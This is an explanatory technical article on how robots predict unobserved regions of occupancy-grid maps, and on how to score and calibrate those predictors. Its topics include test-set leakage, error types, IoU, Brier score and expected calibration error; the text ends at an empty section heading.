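# Validating Learned Predictions of Unobserved Map Regions for Robot Navigation

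## How a robot predicts the parts of a map it has not seen

Map prediction uses a trained model to estimate the layout of space that a robot's sensors have not yet covered. A robot in an unfamiliar building draws its map as it drives, usually with a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. At any moment, much of the building is missing from that map because it lies behind a wall, beyond the sensor's range, or in a room the robot has not entered. Without a prediction, the robot can only plan over what it has measured or make a crude assumption about the rest, such as that it is all open floor. A prediction lets it head for the corridor that probably leads to its goal and put off the alcove that probably leads nowhere.

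The prediction may be wrong, and the robot can detect the error only when it gets there. Anyone deploying such a model on a real robot needs to know how often it is wrong, what consequences its errors have, and whether any could cause a collision. Much of this depends on how the model makes predictions and how much of the unseen map can be predicted at all.

### Occupancy grids, partial maps and frontiers

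Most predictors work on an occupancy grid, a map that divides the floor into small square cells and marks each one free, occupied or unknown. *MapEx* (Ho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses cells 0.1 m wide and stores a free cell as 0, an occupied cell as 1 and an unknown cell as 0.5. When a laser pulse travels four metres and hits a wall, the forty cells along its path become free, the cell at the end becomes occupied, and the cells behind the wall stay unknown.

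The partial map is the occupancy grid the robot has built so far, and its unknown cells make up the unobserved region. The ground-truth map is the complete and correct grid, which a researcher with the building's floor plan has but the robot does not.

A frontier is the boundary between observed free space and unknown space, such as an open doorway with an unscanned room behind it or the far end of a corridor longer than the lidar's range. *MAPLE* (Aladum and Ahmed, 2026) defines a frontier cell as an observed free cell next to an unknown one, and joins neighbouring frontier cells into regions the robot can choose between. In 1997 Yamauchi proposed that a robot explore by driving to a frontier, scanning, updating its map and picking the next frontier. Much exploration software still follows that loop, and the simplest version always picks the nearest frontier.

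Aladum and Ahmed define a map completion as a map that keeps every observed cell as it is and marks every unknown cell as free or occupied. An unknown patch of floor 10 m square, divided into 0.1 m cells, has 10,000 cells and therefore 2^10,000 possible completions, nearly all of them random speckle. A map predictor is a trained model that takes the partial map and estimates the occupancy of its unknown cells. To be useful, it must favor the tiny share of completions that look like buildings.

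### Why buildings are partly predictable

That share is small because people build to patterns. Ho and colleagues point out that offices and hospitals consist largely of repeated rooms along corridors, so a view of part of a floor carries information about the rest. Walls run straight, meet at right angles and continue beyond what the lidar detected. Ericson and Jensfelt (2024) add in *Beyond the Frontier* that floor plans follow rules, symmetries and regularities that nobody can fully write down, so their method learns the patterns from examples.

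One predictor draws unseen walls as a sequence of line segments, much as a language model produces words. In an example using three successive partial maps of one office floor, the model first predicts rooms that do exist along the corridor but places them slightly out of position. After the robot has observed more of the corridor, the predicted walls improve, but the doorways are still out of place. Once the lidar has reached partway into the adjoining rooms, the model gets the doorways and room widths right. The predictions are therefore more accurate near what the robot has measured than farther away.

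Aladum and Ahmed's MAPLE gives a rough measure of how much the observed walls reveal about the unobserved ones, because it uses no training. It extends the observed walls into unknown space, repeats the wall spacing it finds in the partial map, and then divides the remaining space into rooms with random straight cuts. The score is how often a method gives a random occupied unseen cell a higher probability of being occupied than a random free one, so guessing scores 0.5. MAPLE scored about 0.63 to 0.64, and a version that ignored the observed walls scored about 0.47. On the same partial maps, the trained networks of MapEx scored 0.66 to 0.70. MAPLE and MapEx both did better than chance but fell well short of a perfect score of 1.

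Furniture and clutter are harder to predict than walls because their arrangement is less regular, so *P2 Explore* (2024) predicts the floor plan behind the clutter instead of the obstacles themselves. Outdoor terrain is even less regular. Tan, Narasimhan and Nejat (2024) observe that most map predictors assume structured indoor spaces with straight lines and right angles, and they built *4CNet* for ground with bushes, small hills and irregular obstacles.

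### MapEx, step by step

Before neural networks became the usual method, predictors followed explicit rules. Some searched a database for a stored map that resembled the current one and copied in the matching part, while others extended the observed wall lines. MapEx is a good example of a learned predictor, partly because its design is simple and later researchers often compare their work with it.

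MapEx starts from a partial map built by a simulated 360-degree lidar with a range of 20 m. Ho and colleagues assume that the robot knows its exact position and that the lidar makes no errors. MapEx treats the partial map as a greyscale image with one pixel per cell, in which the unobserved areas are holes. Filling holes in images is an old problem in computer vision, called inpainting. MapEx uses LaMa, an existing inpainting network designed for images with large missing areas. An ordinary convolutional network computes each pixel from a small neighbourhood, which provides little information in the middle of a wide hole. LaMa also applies Fourier transforms, which let every output pixel draw on the whole image, so a corridor at one end of the map can influence what the network predicts at the other.

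LaMa comes already trained on ordinary images, and Ho and colleagues trained it further on floor plans of campus buildings at KTH, the technical university in Stockholm. The dataset, documented on KTH's *Understanding indoor environments* page, gives the position of every wall and door. After removing duplicates, they had 149 plans and used 80% for training and 20% for testing, with no building in both sets. To make training examples, they had a simulated robot explore the plans by the nearest-frontier rule, and paired its partial map at various moments with the ground-truth map. The network learned to predict the ground-truth map from the partial map in each of the 2,367 resulting pairs.

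A single network's prediction comes with no measure of its uncertainty. Ho and colleagues therefore also split the training set into three parts and trained a separate copy of LaMa on each to form an ensemble. Each copy fills in the same partial map, and the software computes the mean and variance of the three results for every cell. The variance shows how much the copies disagree, which serves as a measure of uncertainty.

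The mean estimates the chance that a cell contains an obstacle, and the variance measures how much the networks disagree. Suppose the three networks return 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for one cell. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is about 0.13. If all three return 0.6 for another cell, the mean is the same but the variance is zero. The estimate for the first cell depends heavily on which floor plans were used in training, while the estimate for the second does not. A variance of zero means only that the networks agree, not that the cell's state is certain.

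MapEx then scores each frontier by estimating what the lidar would reveal from there. It casts simulated rays from the frontier over the mean map. Each ray adds up the occupancy values of the cells it crosses and stops when the sum reaches 0.8. If the cells ahead hold 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the running sum is 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and the ray ends at the fourth cell. A ray can therefore pass through a weakly predicted wall before stopping at a strongly predicted one. It can also stop without reaching a wall, because forty cells in a row at 0.02, which represent four metres of almost certainly open floor, also add up to 0.8. MapEx sums the variances of the unknown cells that the rays can reach and divides by the distance to the frontier. The robot drives to the frontier with the highest score, updates the partial map on the way, and runs the predictor again. In simulation, this method explored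 campus floors faster than the nearest-frontier rule.

### Diffusion models and neural processes

Averaging the networks' predictions can produce a layout that none of them proposed. Suppose a wall must have one door, either at its left end or at its right, and the networks split between the two. The mean map then shows a door at each end, both half open and half wall, which no real building has. A single network can blur its prediction in a similar way. Tan and colleagues attribute blurry maps with inconsistent structure to models that predict the whole map in a single pass.

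Diffusion models avoid the blur by producing complete layouts one at a time. Such a model learns to remove noise from maps. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, and different starting noise leads to a different layout. *Robust Robotic Exploration and Mapping Using Generative Occupancy Map Synthesis* (Achey, Reed et al., 2025) runs a three-dimensional version on a four-legged robot. At each denoising step, it writes the observed cells back into the partly denoised map, so the model fills only unobserved space and its predictions have to fit around the lidar measurements. *SearchDiffusion* (Karaf, Plotnikov et al., 2026) draws four layouts for each decision, all of which preserve the observed cells, and uses the spread among them at each cell as that cell's uncertainty.

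The four layouts remain separate maps, and a planner can test a plan against each of them. Quilter, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative-Model Predictive Planning for Navigation in Partially Observable Environments*, give the example of a robot with two possible passages ahead, which takes the turn that stays useful whichever passage is real. This approach takes more computation than LaMa, because each layout requires dozens of passes through a network instead of one.

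A neural process predicts individual points instead of producing an image of the whole map. In *Map-Predictive Motion Planning in Unknown Environments*, Elhafsi, Ivanovic and colleagues (2019) use a small network to turn each observed cell's position and state into a list of 256 numbers, then average these lists over all observed cells. A second network takes the average and the coordinates of any unobserved point, and returns the probability that the point is occupied. Averaging works for any number of observed cells, and the robot can query only the points its plan needs, whereas a standard convolutional image network has a size fixed in training. The whole calculation took about 10 milliseconds on a desktop computer. The weakness is that the model predicts each point separately rather than a whole room, so its output does not show whether two neighbouring points belong to the same wall.

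### What each kind of error costs

A planner usually treats a cell as free when its predicted probability of being occupied is below one half. The resulting decision can be wrong in two ways. A false free is an occupied cell predicted to be free, which can lead to a collision. A false occupied is a free cell predicted to be occupied, which causes a detour or hides a route.

In *FlatLands*, Bhattacharjee, Campbell and Shome (2026) ran a test that makes it possible to count the consequences of both. They estimated the visible floor from single camera images, filled in the unseen floor by various methods, and had a planner look for a route to a goal in 4,000 tasks where a real route existed. They checked each route against the true floor, without moving a robot. The shares below are calculated from their results.

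| Method for the unseen floor | No route found | Route leaves the real floor | Route entirely on real floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume it is all floor | 0% | 37.32% | 62.68% |
| One predicted map (U-Net) | 13.15% | 8.65% | 78.20% |
| Four sampled maps, risk-weighted | 4.27% | 12.45% | 83.28% |

A planner that assumes floor everywhere cannot miss a route that exists, but more than a third of its routes ran off the real floor. The planner with a single predicted map had fewer bad routes, under 9%, but found no way through in 13% of tasks. The planner with four sampled maps could enter any cell that at least one sample marked as floor, with a higher penalty where fewer samples agreed. It found the most good routes but also more bad ones than the single-map planner, which the success rate alone does not show. Some of the errors are in the visible floor, which the camera software also had to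 estimate, so the table does not measure prediction alone.

How much either error matters depends on what the robot does with the prediction. In exploration, the prediction only decides which frontier the robot visits next, and the robot normally drives there over observed free cells. Suppose frontier A is 5 m away and would reveal 100 unknown cells, and frontier B is 10 m away and would reveal 400. Scored by cells per metre, A gets 20 and B gets 40, so the robot goes to B. If the predictor wrongly places a wall across the room behind B, so that only 150 cells seem visible, B's score drops to 15 and the robot goes to A. A false free prediction raises a frontier's score instead, and sends the robot on a long trip to a room that turns out to be a cupboard. Both errors waste time. The false occupied error perhaps lasts longer, because the robot may leave a low-scoring frontier until the end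 of the run, and the error stays uncorrected until the robot goes there.

A false occupied prediction can waste time, and if it blocks the only way to a known goal, a planner that treats predictions as certain finds no route at all. Elhafsi and colleagues point this out, so they penalize routes through cells that are probably occupied but don't forbid them. A false free prediction leads the robot towards a passage that does not exist, and it has to turn back. The robot only has to make a detour as long as it checks every cell with its own sensors before driving onto it.

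A false free prediction is most dangerous at high speed. Poor knowledge of the space around a blind corner limits how fast a robot can go, as *Enhanced Robot Planning and Perception through Environment Prediction* (2024) notes, and predicting that space lets it go faster. Suppose a robot brakes at 2 m/s² and has 1 m of observed free floor in front of it. From 2 m/s it stops in 1 m. From 3 m/s it needs 2.25 m, so it relies on 1.25 m of floor that it has predicted but not observed. If an obstacle stands just past the observed floor, the robot hits it at about 2.2 m/s even if it starts braking immediately. A false occupied prediction in the same place would only make it slow down unnecessarily.

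### Why no predictor can always be right

Better training reduces both errors, but only up to a point. Suppose two buildings are identical in every cell the robot has observed, including a closed door at the end of a corridor. The door opens onto a second corridor in building A and a shallow store cupboard in building B. A predictor that gives one answer per partial map must give the same answer for both buildings, so it will be wrong in at least one. More layers or more training data cannot help, because the input does not contain the difference between the buildings.

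Bhattacharjee and colleagues built one partial map that fits five different real floors. They overlaid partial views from five scenes and kept only what the views had in common. Any two of the five true floor maps differ in 268 to 1,438 of the 5,126 cells to be predicted. The best single predictions came close to four of the five maps and missed the one most unlike the others. The models that draw several samples also missed it.

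What a predictor can do is state how often each case occurs. Suppose that among all buildings that match the partial map, 70% have the corridor. Let q be the predictor's stated probability of a corridor, and penalise it by the squared distance from the truth, which is 1 when there is a corridor and 0 when there is not. The average penalty is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q².

The penalty's derivative is 2(q − 0.7), so the penalty is smallest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. A predictor that always draws the corridor (q = 1) has a penalty of 0.30. The best possible output is the true probability, and the remaining penalty of 0.21 comes from the ambiguity of the partial map.

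One probability for each cell still does not capture how the cells depend on each other. If the second corridor exists, all forty cells along its first four metres are free, and if it does not, nearly all of them are occupied. Each cell rightly gets a 0.7 chance of being free, and the chance that all four metres are clear is also 0.7. A planner that multiplies the cell probabilities as if they were independent would instead get 0.7^40, less than one in a million. This is the main theoretical argument for models that sample whole layouts, since seven samples in ten would show the complete corridor.

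Repeated measurement reduces random sensor error. A lidar reading may be a few centimetres off, but the robot can measure the wall again, and the random errors shrink as readings accumulate. Systematic errors do not shrink this way; glass, for example, can cause lidar errors however often it is scanned. Running the predictor a hundred times on the same partial map only yields the 0.7 more precisely. The prediction error disappears when the robot opens the door and looks. A different kind of input can also reduce it, because ambiguity depends on what the model receives. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that converting a camera image into a floor grid discards visual information. A sign reading "Storage" would tell a person what is behind the door, but an occupancy grid does not record it.

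### Distribution shift

The 70% figure was a frequency among buildings, and it holds only for the buildings that were counted. Distribution shift is a difference between the environments used to train or calibrate a model and those where a robot uses it. For example, a robot in a warehouse might use a predictor trained on offices. Its lidar detects a long, straight aisle between two rows of racks, which looks much like an office corridor in the occupancy grid. The predictor fills the space on either side with small rooms that have doors at regular intervals, because these usually lie beside office corridors. Behind the racks, however, are another aisle and more racks. Some of the predicted floor is actually shelving (a false free), and some of the predicted walls stand across open aisles (a false occupied).

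Distribution shift and ambiguity are separate problems. In the office, the predictor may correctly give a probability of 0.7 that a door opens onto a corridor, because seven in ten such doors do. In the warehouse, it may also give 0.7, with the same three networks in agreement, when the true frequency is 0.1. Aladum and Ahmed avoid training partly because performance may drop in unfamiliar environments, and *SenseExpo* (Gao, Que and colleagues, 2025) describes existing global predictors as prone to distortion when the layout is new. This risk applies to the systems described here. MapEx, for example, learned what buildings look like from a single university campus.

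## Scoring predicted maps against held-out buildings

To measure how often a predictor is wrong, a researcher needs complete plans of buildings that were not used in training. The researcher hides most of each plan, runs the predictor on the rest, and compares its output with the hidden part. Careless choices at any step can make the predictor look better than it is.

### Making a test set

In *P² Explore*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2024) made their test cases from the KTH floor plans. They drew the walls on a grid of 0.2 m cells, found each building's interior by flood fill from one indoor point, and added random obstacles of different sizes to imitate clutter. A simulated robot with a 12 m lidar then explored each plan from a random start. Whenever it picked a frontier, they saved the partial map and the true floor plan of the 128 by 128 cell square around that frontier. One building gives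 many of these pairs, from early in the exploration to near its end.

Ericson and Jensfelt spread waypoints through each plan, computed a path between every pair, and had a virtual robot scan every 80 cm along the way, without using an exploration rule. This produced 6.4 million partial maps from 164 plans, about 39,000 for each. Neighbouring maps on a path differ by a single scan, so the number of plans measures such a dataset's coverage better than the number of maps.

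Researchers comparing predictors should have them all complete the same partial maps. Aladum and Ahmed had a nearest-frontier robot explore each building and saved its map at 20%, 40% and 60% coverage. MAPLE, MapEx and an older learned predictor, IG-Hector, then filled in those maps. If each method had steered its own robot, one could have scored well because the areas its robot had not yet explored were easy to predict.

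The plans need repairs before they can serve as ground truth. The KTH files store each room as a closed shape, and nothing joins the walls of two rooms at a doorway, so simulated lidar beams can enter the hollow between the walls. Ericson and Jensfelt closed these gaps with short wall segments and treated every door as open. Ho and colleagues corrected errors in their processed maps by hand.

The score should cover only the cells the robot has not observed. Suppose a plan has 100 wall cells, the robot has observed 60 of them, and the predictor marks the other 40 as free. The resulting map has 60% of the wall cells right, but the predictor found none of the walls it had to predict. Ho and colleagues scored MapEx over the whole building footprint, including measured cells. That suits their purpose of comparing the final maps from different exploration methods, but it does not measure the predictor's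 accuracy separately.

Some unknown cells have no ground truth, for example where the original scan of the building has a hole. Bhattacharjee and colleagues score only cells that are both unobserved and labelled, and *GEM-Occ* (2026), a method for mapping rooms from camera images, applies the same kind of mask. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also discarded the 120,449 of 391,024 cases in which the camera saw less than 10% of the true floor. A robot that has just reached a doorway will meet such cases, so scores on the remaining cases probably overstate performance somewhat.

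### Keeping test buildings out of the training data

If the third floor of an office block is in the training set and the fourth floor, with the same layout, is in the test set, the network can score very well by reproducing the third floor from memory instead of predicting the layout. This is leakage, meaning that information about the test buildings reaches the model during training.

Ericson and Jensfelt warn that the KTH collection contains duplicated plans and that floors of the same building are strongly alike, so shuffling all the plans before dividing them would put near-copies of training plans in the test set. They removed the duplicates and, before shuffling, split the list at a point between two buildings. Ho and colleagues likewise divided MapEx's 149 plans by building. Song and colleagues removed similar plans, which left 140, and assigned 70% of those to training, 15% to testing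 and 15% to validation, which they used to choose the best version of the network. Their split prevents this overlap only if they caught every similar pair. Splitting by building keeps floors of the same building together, although two buildings of the same design can still end up on opposite sides.

Other collections also contain duplicate or near-duplicate plans. The cleaning described in *LayoutGKN* (2025) cut RPLAN, a collection of Asian apartment plans, from over 88,000 plans to about 46,000 by removing near-duplicates and plans with disconnected rooms. *MSD* (2024), a dataset of Swiss residential buildings, keeps one floor from each group that shares a layout. *ModRes* (2026) reduces each plan to seven numbers, the counts and areas of its main room types, and drops one of any two plans with identical numbers. This catches a mirrored copy but misses a copy in which one wall has moved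 slightly. *ResPlan* (2025) compared plans in all eight orientations produced by quarter turns and mirroring, and flagged a pair when the best overlap reached 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1.

If a share s of the test plans has near-duplicates in the training set, and the model scores g higher on those plans than on the rest, leakage raises the average score by s × g. Abouagour and Garyfallidis found that 154 of their 1,632 test plans (9.4%) had a near-duplicate in the training set. Removing them lowered a room-labeling model's accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points, which implies a gap of about 1.6 points.

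*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found a far larger effect in models that draw road maps from a car's sensor data. In the driving dataset nuScenes, 85.5% of the test samples lay within 5 m of a training sample, because the cars had driven the same streets repeatedly. On a new split with separate streets for training and testing, some methods lost more than 45 points of mean average precision (out of 100), and some earlier conclusions about which design choices helped no longer held.

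Neither result comes from an indoor map predictor. Memorising a floor helps a network that fills in a map cell by cell more than it helps a model that only names rooms, so the road-map result is probably the better guide to the risk.

Leakage can also enter through other parts of the system. *MapExRL* (2025) adds a trained frontier-choosing policy to MapEx's predictor, so its test buildings have to be new to both. It uses seven plans to train the policy and five to test it, all outside the predictor's training set. Tuning on the test set is a milder form of leakage. Song and colleagues compared values of one planner setting in a building from their test set, and their main comparison uses the value that did best there, about 0.08.

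A stricter split separates units larger than buildings. Splitting the KTH plans by building still tests the predictor on the campus where it was trained. *WAFFLE* (2024), a worldwide collection of floor plan images, assigns whole countries to training or testing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues keep each scene entirely in training or testing and also hold out one entire dataset.

### Four scores, cell by cell

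Let N be the number of scored cells. For cell i, let yᵢ be 1 if the cell is occupied and 0 if it is free, and let pᵢ be the predicted probability that it is occupied. Marking cells occupied when pᵢ is at least 0.5, and free otherwise, sorts them into four groups: correctly marked occupied (TP), correctly marked free (TN), wrongly marked occupied (FP) and wrongly marked free (FN).

Intersection over union, or IoU, measures overlap. It divides the cells that both maps mark as occupied by the cells that at least one of them marks as occupied:

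IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

Some researchers report F1 instead, which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). When both metrics are computed from the same counts, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so they rank predictors identically.

ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the measure by which MAPLE scored about 0.63. Pair every occupied cell with every free cell, and let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of occupied and free cells. Then

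ROC-AUC = (pairs where the occupied cell has the higher p + ½ × tied pairs) / (n₁ × n₀).

The Brier score is the average squared distance between probability and truth, and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of a penalty that grows without limit as a wrong prediction becomes more confident. For both, lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

NLL = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

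Suppose two of ten unknown cells are occupied. Predictor A gives every cell a 0.1 probability of being occupied. Predictor B gives 0.6 to the two occupied cells and to two of the free ones, and 0.1 to the other six.

| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Cells right | 80% | 80% |
| IoU of occupied cells | 0 | 0.5 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| NLL | 0.54 | 0.35 |
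| False free cells | 2 | 0 |
| False occupied cells | 0 | 2 |

Predictor A marks every cell free, so its overlap is 0. Its Brier score is (2 × 0.81 + 8 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.17. Predictor B marks four cells occupied and is right about two, so its overlap is 2/4. Its Brier score is (2 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.11. Both predictors classify eight of the ten cells correctly, but A misses both obstacles, while B marks two free cells as occupied.

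IoU also depends on which class it counts. For free cells, A's overlap is 8/10 and B's is 6/8, so A now scores higher, 0.80 to 0.75. The choice of class also matters on real data, where Bhattacharjee and colleagues score the overlap of floor. In their held-out dataset, 85.4% of the scored cells are floor, so marking every cell as floor gives an IoU of 0.854. Their best single-map network, U-Net, scored 0.870. They then selected 1,386 cases in which the camera saw at most a fifth of the floor and most of the unseen cells were not floor. On these cases, the all-floor guess fell to 0.191 and U-Net scored 0.468.

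Aladum and Ahmed computed all four scores, counting occupied cells for IoU, on ten KTH plans and ten maps built from real sensor data. These are their results for a sensor range of 20 m:

| Buildings | Method | ROC-AUC | IoU | Brier | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTH plans | MAPLE | 0.630 | 0.154 | 0.074 | 0.99 |
| KTH plans | MapEx | 0.678 | 0.167 | 0.069 | 0.84 |
| KTH plans | IG-Hector | 0.662 | 0.192 | 0.079 | 1.18 |
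| Real sensor maps | MAPLE | 0.632 | 0.185 | 0.160 | 2.22 |
| Real sensor maps | MapEx | 0.669 | 0.131 | 0.169 | 2.14 |
| Real sensor maps | IG-Hector | 0.656 | 0.142 | 0.199 | 3.10 |

Each of the three methods is best in at least one column, so a researcher who reports only one score can pick one that favors a particular method. Brier scores and NLL can't be compared between the two groups of buildings, because both depend on how common occupied cells are. The Brier score can also fail to reveal that a method finds no walls. When Aladum and Ahmed made MAPLE ignore the observed walls, its IoU fell from 0.15–0.19 to 0, but its Brier score and NLL did not consistently get worse.

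Thin walls partly explain the low IoU values. If a predictor places a wall one cell thick and 40 cells long 10 cm from its true position, all 40 predicted wall cells are wrongly marked occupied and all 40 true wall cells are wrongly marked free. This gives an IoU of 0, the same as missing the wall entirely, and a worse Brier score than missing it. However, a wall 10 cm out of place is nearly as good as a correct one for choosing a frontier.

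NLL becomes infinite if an occupied cell has a predicted probability of exactly 0, so Aladum and Ahmed limit all probabilities to between 10⁻⁹ and 1 − 10⁻⁹. With natural logarithms, an occupied cell at the lower limit has a loss of 20.7, while one at 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. Predicting 0.5 everywhere would give an NLL of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.25. On the KTH plans, MapEx has a much better Brier score than this but a worse NLL. Completely confident mistakes on about 4% of the cells would be enough to explain the difference, which suggests poor calibration. The NLL also depends on the chosen limit, since each such mistake would have a loss of only 6.9 with a limit of 10⁻³.

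The four scores measure the accuracy of a single probability map, so they are not enough for a model that draws several layouts. Some researchers report the score of the best sample. For the diffusion model of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the IoU on the held-out dataset was 0.734 for the first sample and 0.890 for the best of four. But picking the best sample requires the ground truth, which a robot does not have, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also use an energy score, for which lower is better. It is the average distance from the samples to the truth minus half the average distance between the samples, where distance is 1 − IoU.

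Suppose two layouts are equally likely and lie 0.4 apart. A model that always draws the same one scores 0.2 on average. A model that draws each half the time is also 0.2 from the truth on average, but its samples differ from each other by an average of 0.2. The score subtracts half of that difference, which leaves 0.1. On the held-out dataset, U-Net's single map scored 0.130 and the best sampling model scored 0.095.

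### Errors that an average hides

A 50 m by 20 m floor mapped in 0.1 m cells has 100,000 cells. Twenty doorways, each 0.9 m wide in a wall one cell thick, take up 180 of them. If a predictor marks every doorway as wall and gets everything else right, a planner using its map would find no route out of any room, yet 99.8% of the cells are correct and, if the floor has 5,000 wall cells, the wall IoU is 0.97.

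Ong and Teo (2026) reported a real case of this kind in *Semantic-Aware Predictive Mapping for Exploration and Navigation*. They inserted closed doors at room and corridor entrances in some of the partial maps. In an occupancy grid, a closed door is made of occupied cells, just like a wall, but the ground-truth map still shows the room behind it. They trained two versions of CogniPlan, an existing layout predictor, on the same maps from 500 rooms, 50 of which had inserted doors. One version received only the occupancy grid, and the other also received a layer marking which cells were doors.

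Over the full maps, the model had a slightly lower IoU with door information (0.509) than without it (0.517). Ong and Teo then scored only the unknown cells within 10 pixels of a door, where the F1 was 1.0 with door information and 0.03 without it. The model without door information had predicted occupied space throughout those areas, a false occupied error that hides whole rooms from the robot.

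The test was very small, with 5 rooms in 7 layouts and 8 artificial doors. Ong and Teo ran no significance test and caution against treating the perfect score as a precise measurement. A door-aware model would surely score below 1.0 in a real building. The experiment is still good evidence about scoring, because the full-map numbers did not reveal that one model failed at almost every door.

Restricting the score to the edges of rooms does not solve the problem by itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues scored a band extending about 0.27 m on either side of the floor's edge. On the held-out dataset, the all-floor guess still scored higher than U-Net in this band (0.820 versus 0.809), because most of the band is floor. The score also has to distinguish the two types of error.

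Song and colleagues report precision, the share of predicted wall cells that are real, and recall, the share of real wall cells that the network found. Their own network had the best F1, 0.801 against 0.749 for a standard U-Net, because its precision was 84.6% compared with 70.1%. U-Net had the higher recall, 80.4% compared with 76.1%. Giving up some recall for precision is reasonable for exploration. For a robot that relies on predictions to drive fast, U-Net might be safer despite its lower F1, since it misses fewer walls.

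Ericson and Jensfelt measure the error in predicting how many cells a scan from a frontier would reveal, a quantity that an exploring robot uses. The median error was 1,195 cells with no predicted walls, 452 with an image network, and 236 with their own line-segment predictor. The image network overestimated the number of cells at 86% of the frontiers, and their own predictor did so at 67%. An overestimate usually means that the predicted map lacks a wall that would block the view, so both networks probably made more false free errors than false occupied ones.

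### A practical scoring list

Readers can judge whether a map predictor suits a particular robot if the report on it includes the following breakdowns, each computed on unknown cells in held-out buildings.

- Scores per building, with the number of buildings. Partial maps from one building resemble each other, so error bars should come from resampling whole buildings, as Aladum and Ahmed did for their exploration results. Ericson and Jensfelt give their median errors to within two cells on the strength of 1.46 million frontiers, but all of these lie on one campus.
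- The score of a trivial predictor that marks every unknown cell free, on the same cells.
- Scores by how much of the building the robot has seen, for example at 20%, 40% and 60%. *GEM-Occ* condenses such a series into the area under the accuracy curve, but that is another average, and a poor start can disappear in it.
- Scores by distance from observed space, for example up to 1 m, from 1 to 3 m, and beyond. Most unknown cells may be far away, but a braking robot depends on the nearest ones.
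- Scores by error type, as two separate rates: the share of occupied cells predicted free, FN / (TP + FN), and the share of free cells predicted occupied, FP / (FP + TN). In the ten-cell example, predictor A has rates of 100% and 0%, and predictor B has 0% and 25%.
- Scores near doors and corridor junctions, within a fixed radius that the researcher sets before looking at the results. The most useful figures are counts: how many real openings the predicted map closes, how many it invents, and how many doors and junctions the test contained.

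## Checking whether the predictor's confidence is right

Planners often use the predicted probability itself as well as the label obtained by thresholding it. A robot may take a shortcut across a cell with a predicted 2% chance of being occupied but go around one with a 20% chance, so a good choice of route depends on those probabilities being accurate. A predictor is calibrated if about 20% of the cells it gives a 20% chance of being occupied are occupied, and likewise for every other percentage. MapEx's poor log-likelihood on the KTH plans suggests that its probabilities are not calibrated.

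### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To check calibration, a researcher runs the predictor on held-out buildings, sorts the unobserved cells into bins by predicted probability, and counts the occupied cells in each bin. A reliability diagram plots each bin's average prediction on the horizontal axis and its observed share of occupied cells on the vertical axis. If the predictor is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Suppose 1,000 unobserved cells fall into three bins:

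| Cells in bin | Average predicted chance of being occupied | Cells really occupied | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 5% | 80 | 10% | 5 points |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 50% | 0 |
| 100 | 90% | 70 | 70% | 20 points |

The cells in the 5% bin are the dangerous ones. A planner would treat them as nearly safe, but they contain obstacles twice as often as predicted, and they include 80 of the 200 occupied cells. The gap in the 90% bin comes from predicted walls that do not exist, which cause the robot to take detours.

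The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of cells in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |fₘ − cₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of cells in bin m, N is the total number of cells, fₘ is the observed share and cₘ is the average prediction. In the example, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.06.

*RELIOCC* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula with 15 bins, but it bins the probability of the label the model chose and compares it with the share of correct labels. A cell with a 10% chance of being occupied then counts as free with 90% confidence. This version can hide errors in which occupied cells are labeled free. Suppose a model labels 100 cells free and 100 cells occupied, all with 90% confidence, and 80 of the free labels and all of the occupied labels are correct. The accuracy is 180/200, or 90%,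 so the gap is zero, even though cells given a 10% chance of being occupied are occupied 20% of the time. A robot that may drive into those cells needs the version that bins the chance of being occupied.

A predictor can have a low ECE without being useful. In the ten-cell example used to compare scores, A gives every cell 0.1 and finds neither obstacle, while B finds both, yet both predictors have an ECE of 0.1. If A gave every cell 0.2, its ECE would be zero, but it still could not distinguish a wall from open floor. The Brier score does depend on how well a predictor makes that distinction, so it makes sense to report both scores.

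A predictor can also be calibrated on average but wrong in the places that matter most. Suppose it gives 1,000 cells a 10% chance of being occupied, and 100 of them are. If 100 of the 1,000 cells lie in doorways and 40 of those are occupied, only 60 of the other 900 are. The average is right, but the true chance in doorways is 40%, and routes between rooms go through them. A researcher can catch this error by drawing separate reliability diagrams for doorways, for cells near observed space, and for cells far from it.

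### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair for a badly calibrated network. For each cell, the network computes a number z and converts it to a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Temperature scaling divides z by a single positive number T, the same for every cell:

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A T above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5. With T = 2, 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.05 becomes 0.19. A researcher picks the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on buildings set aside for this purpose, and measures the ECE on other buildings. This leaves the network unchanged and moves no cell across the 0.5 threshold, so the IoU stays the same.

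Temperature scaling works poorly when the predictor makes a few mistakes with near certainty. If the predictor gives an occupied cell a 10⁻⁹ probability of being occupied, a temperature of 2 raises that only to about 0.00003. Raising it to 0.04 takes a temperature of about 6.5, which would also lower a correct prediction of 0.95 to 0.61.

A single temperature also cannot fix calibration errors that vary from place to place. Suppose a network labels every cell with 90% confidence, but 90% of its labels are correct close to the robot and 60% are correct far away. If there are equally many cells of each kind, the best single temperature lowers the confidence to 75% everywhere. The pooled ECE falls to zero, but the network is now underconfident nearby and still overconfident far away.

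### Where an uncertainty estimate comes from

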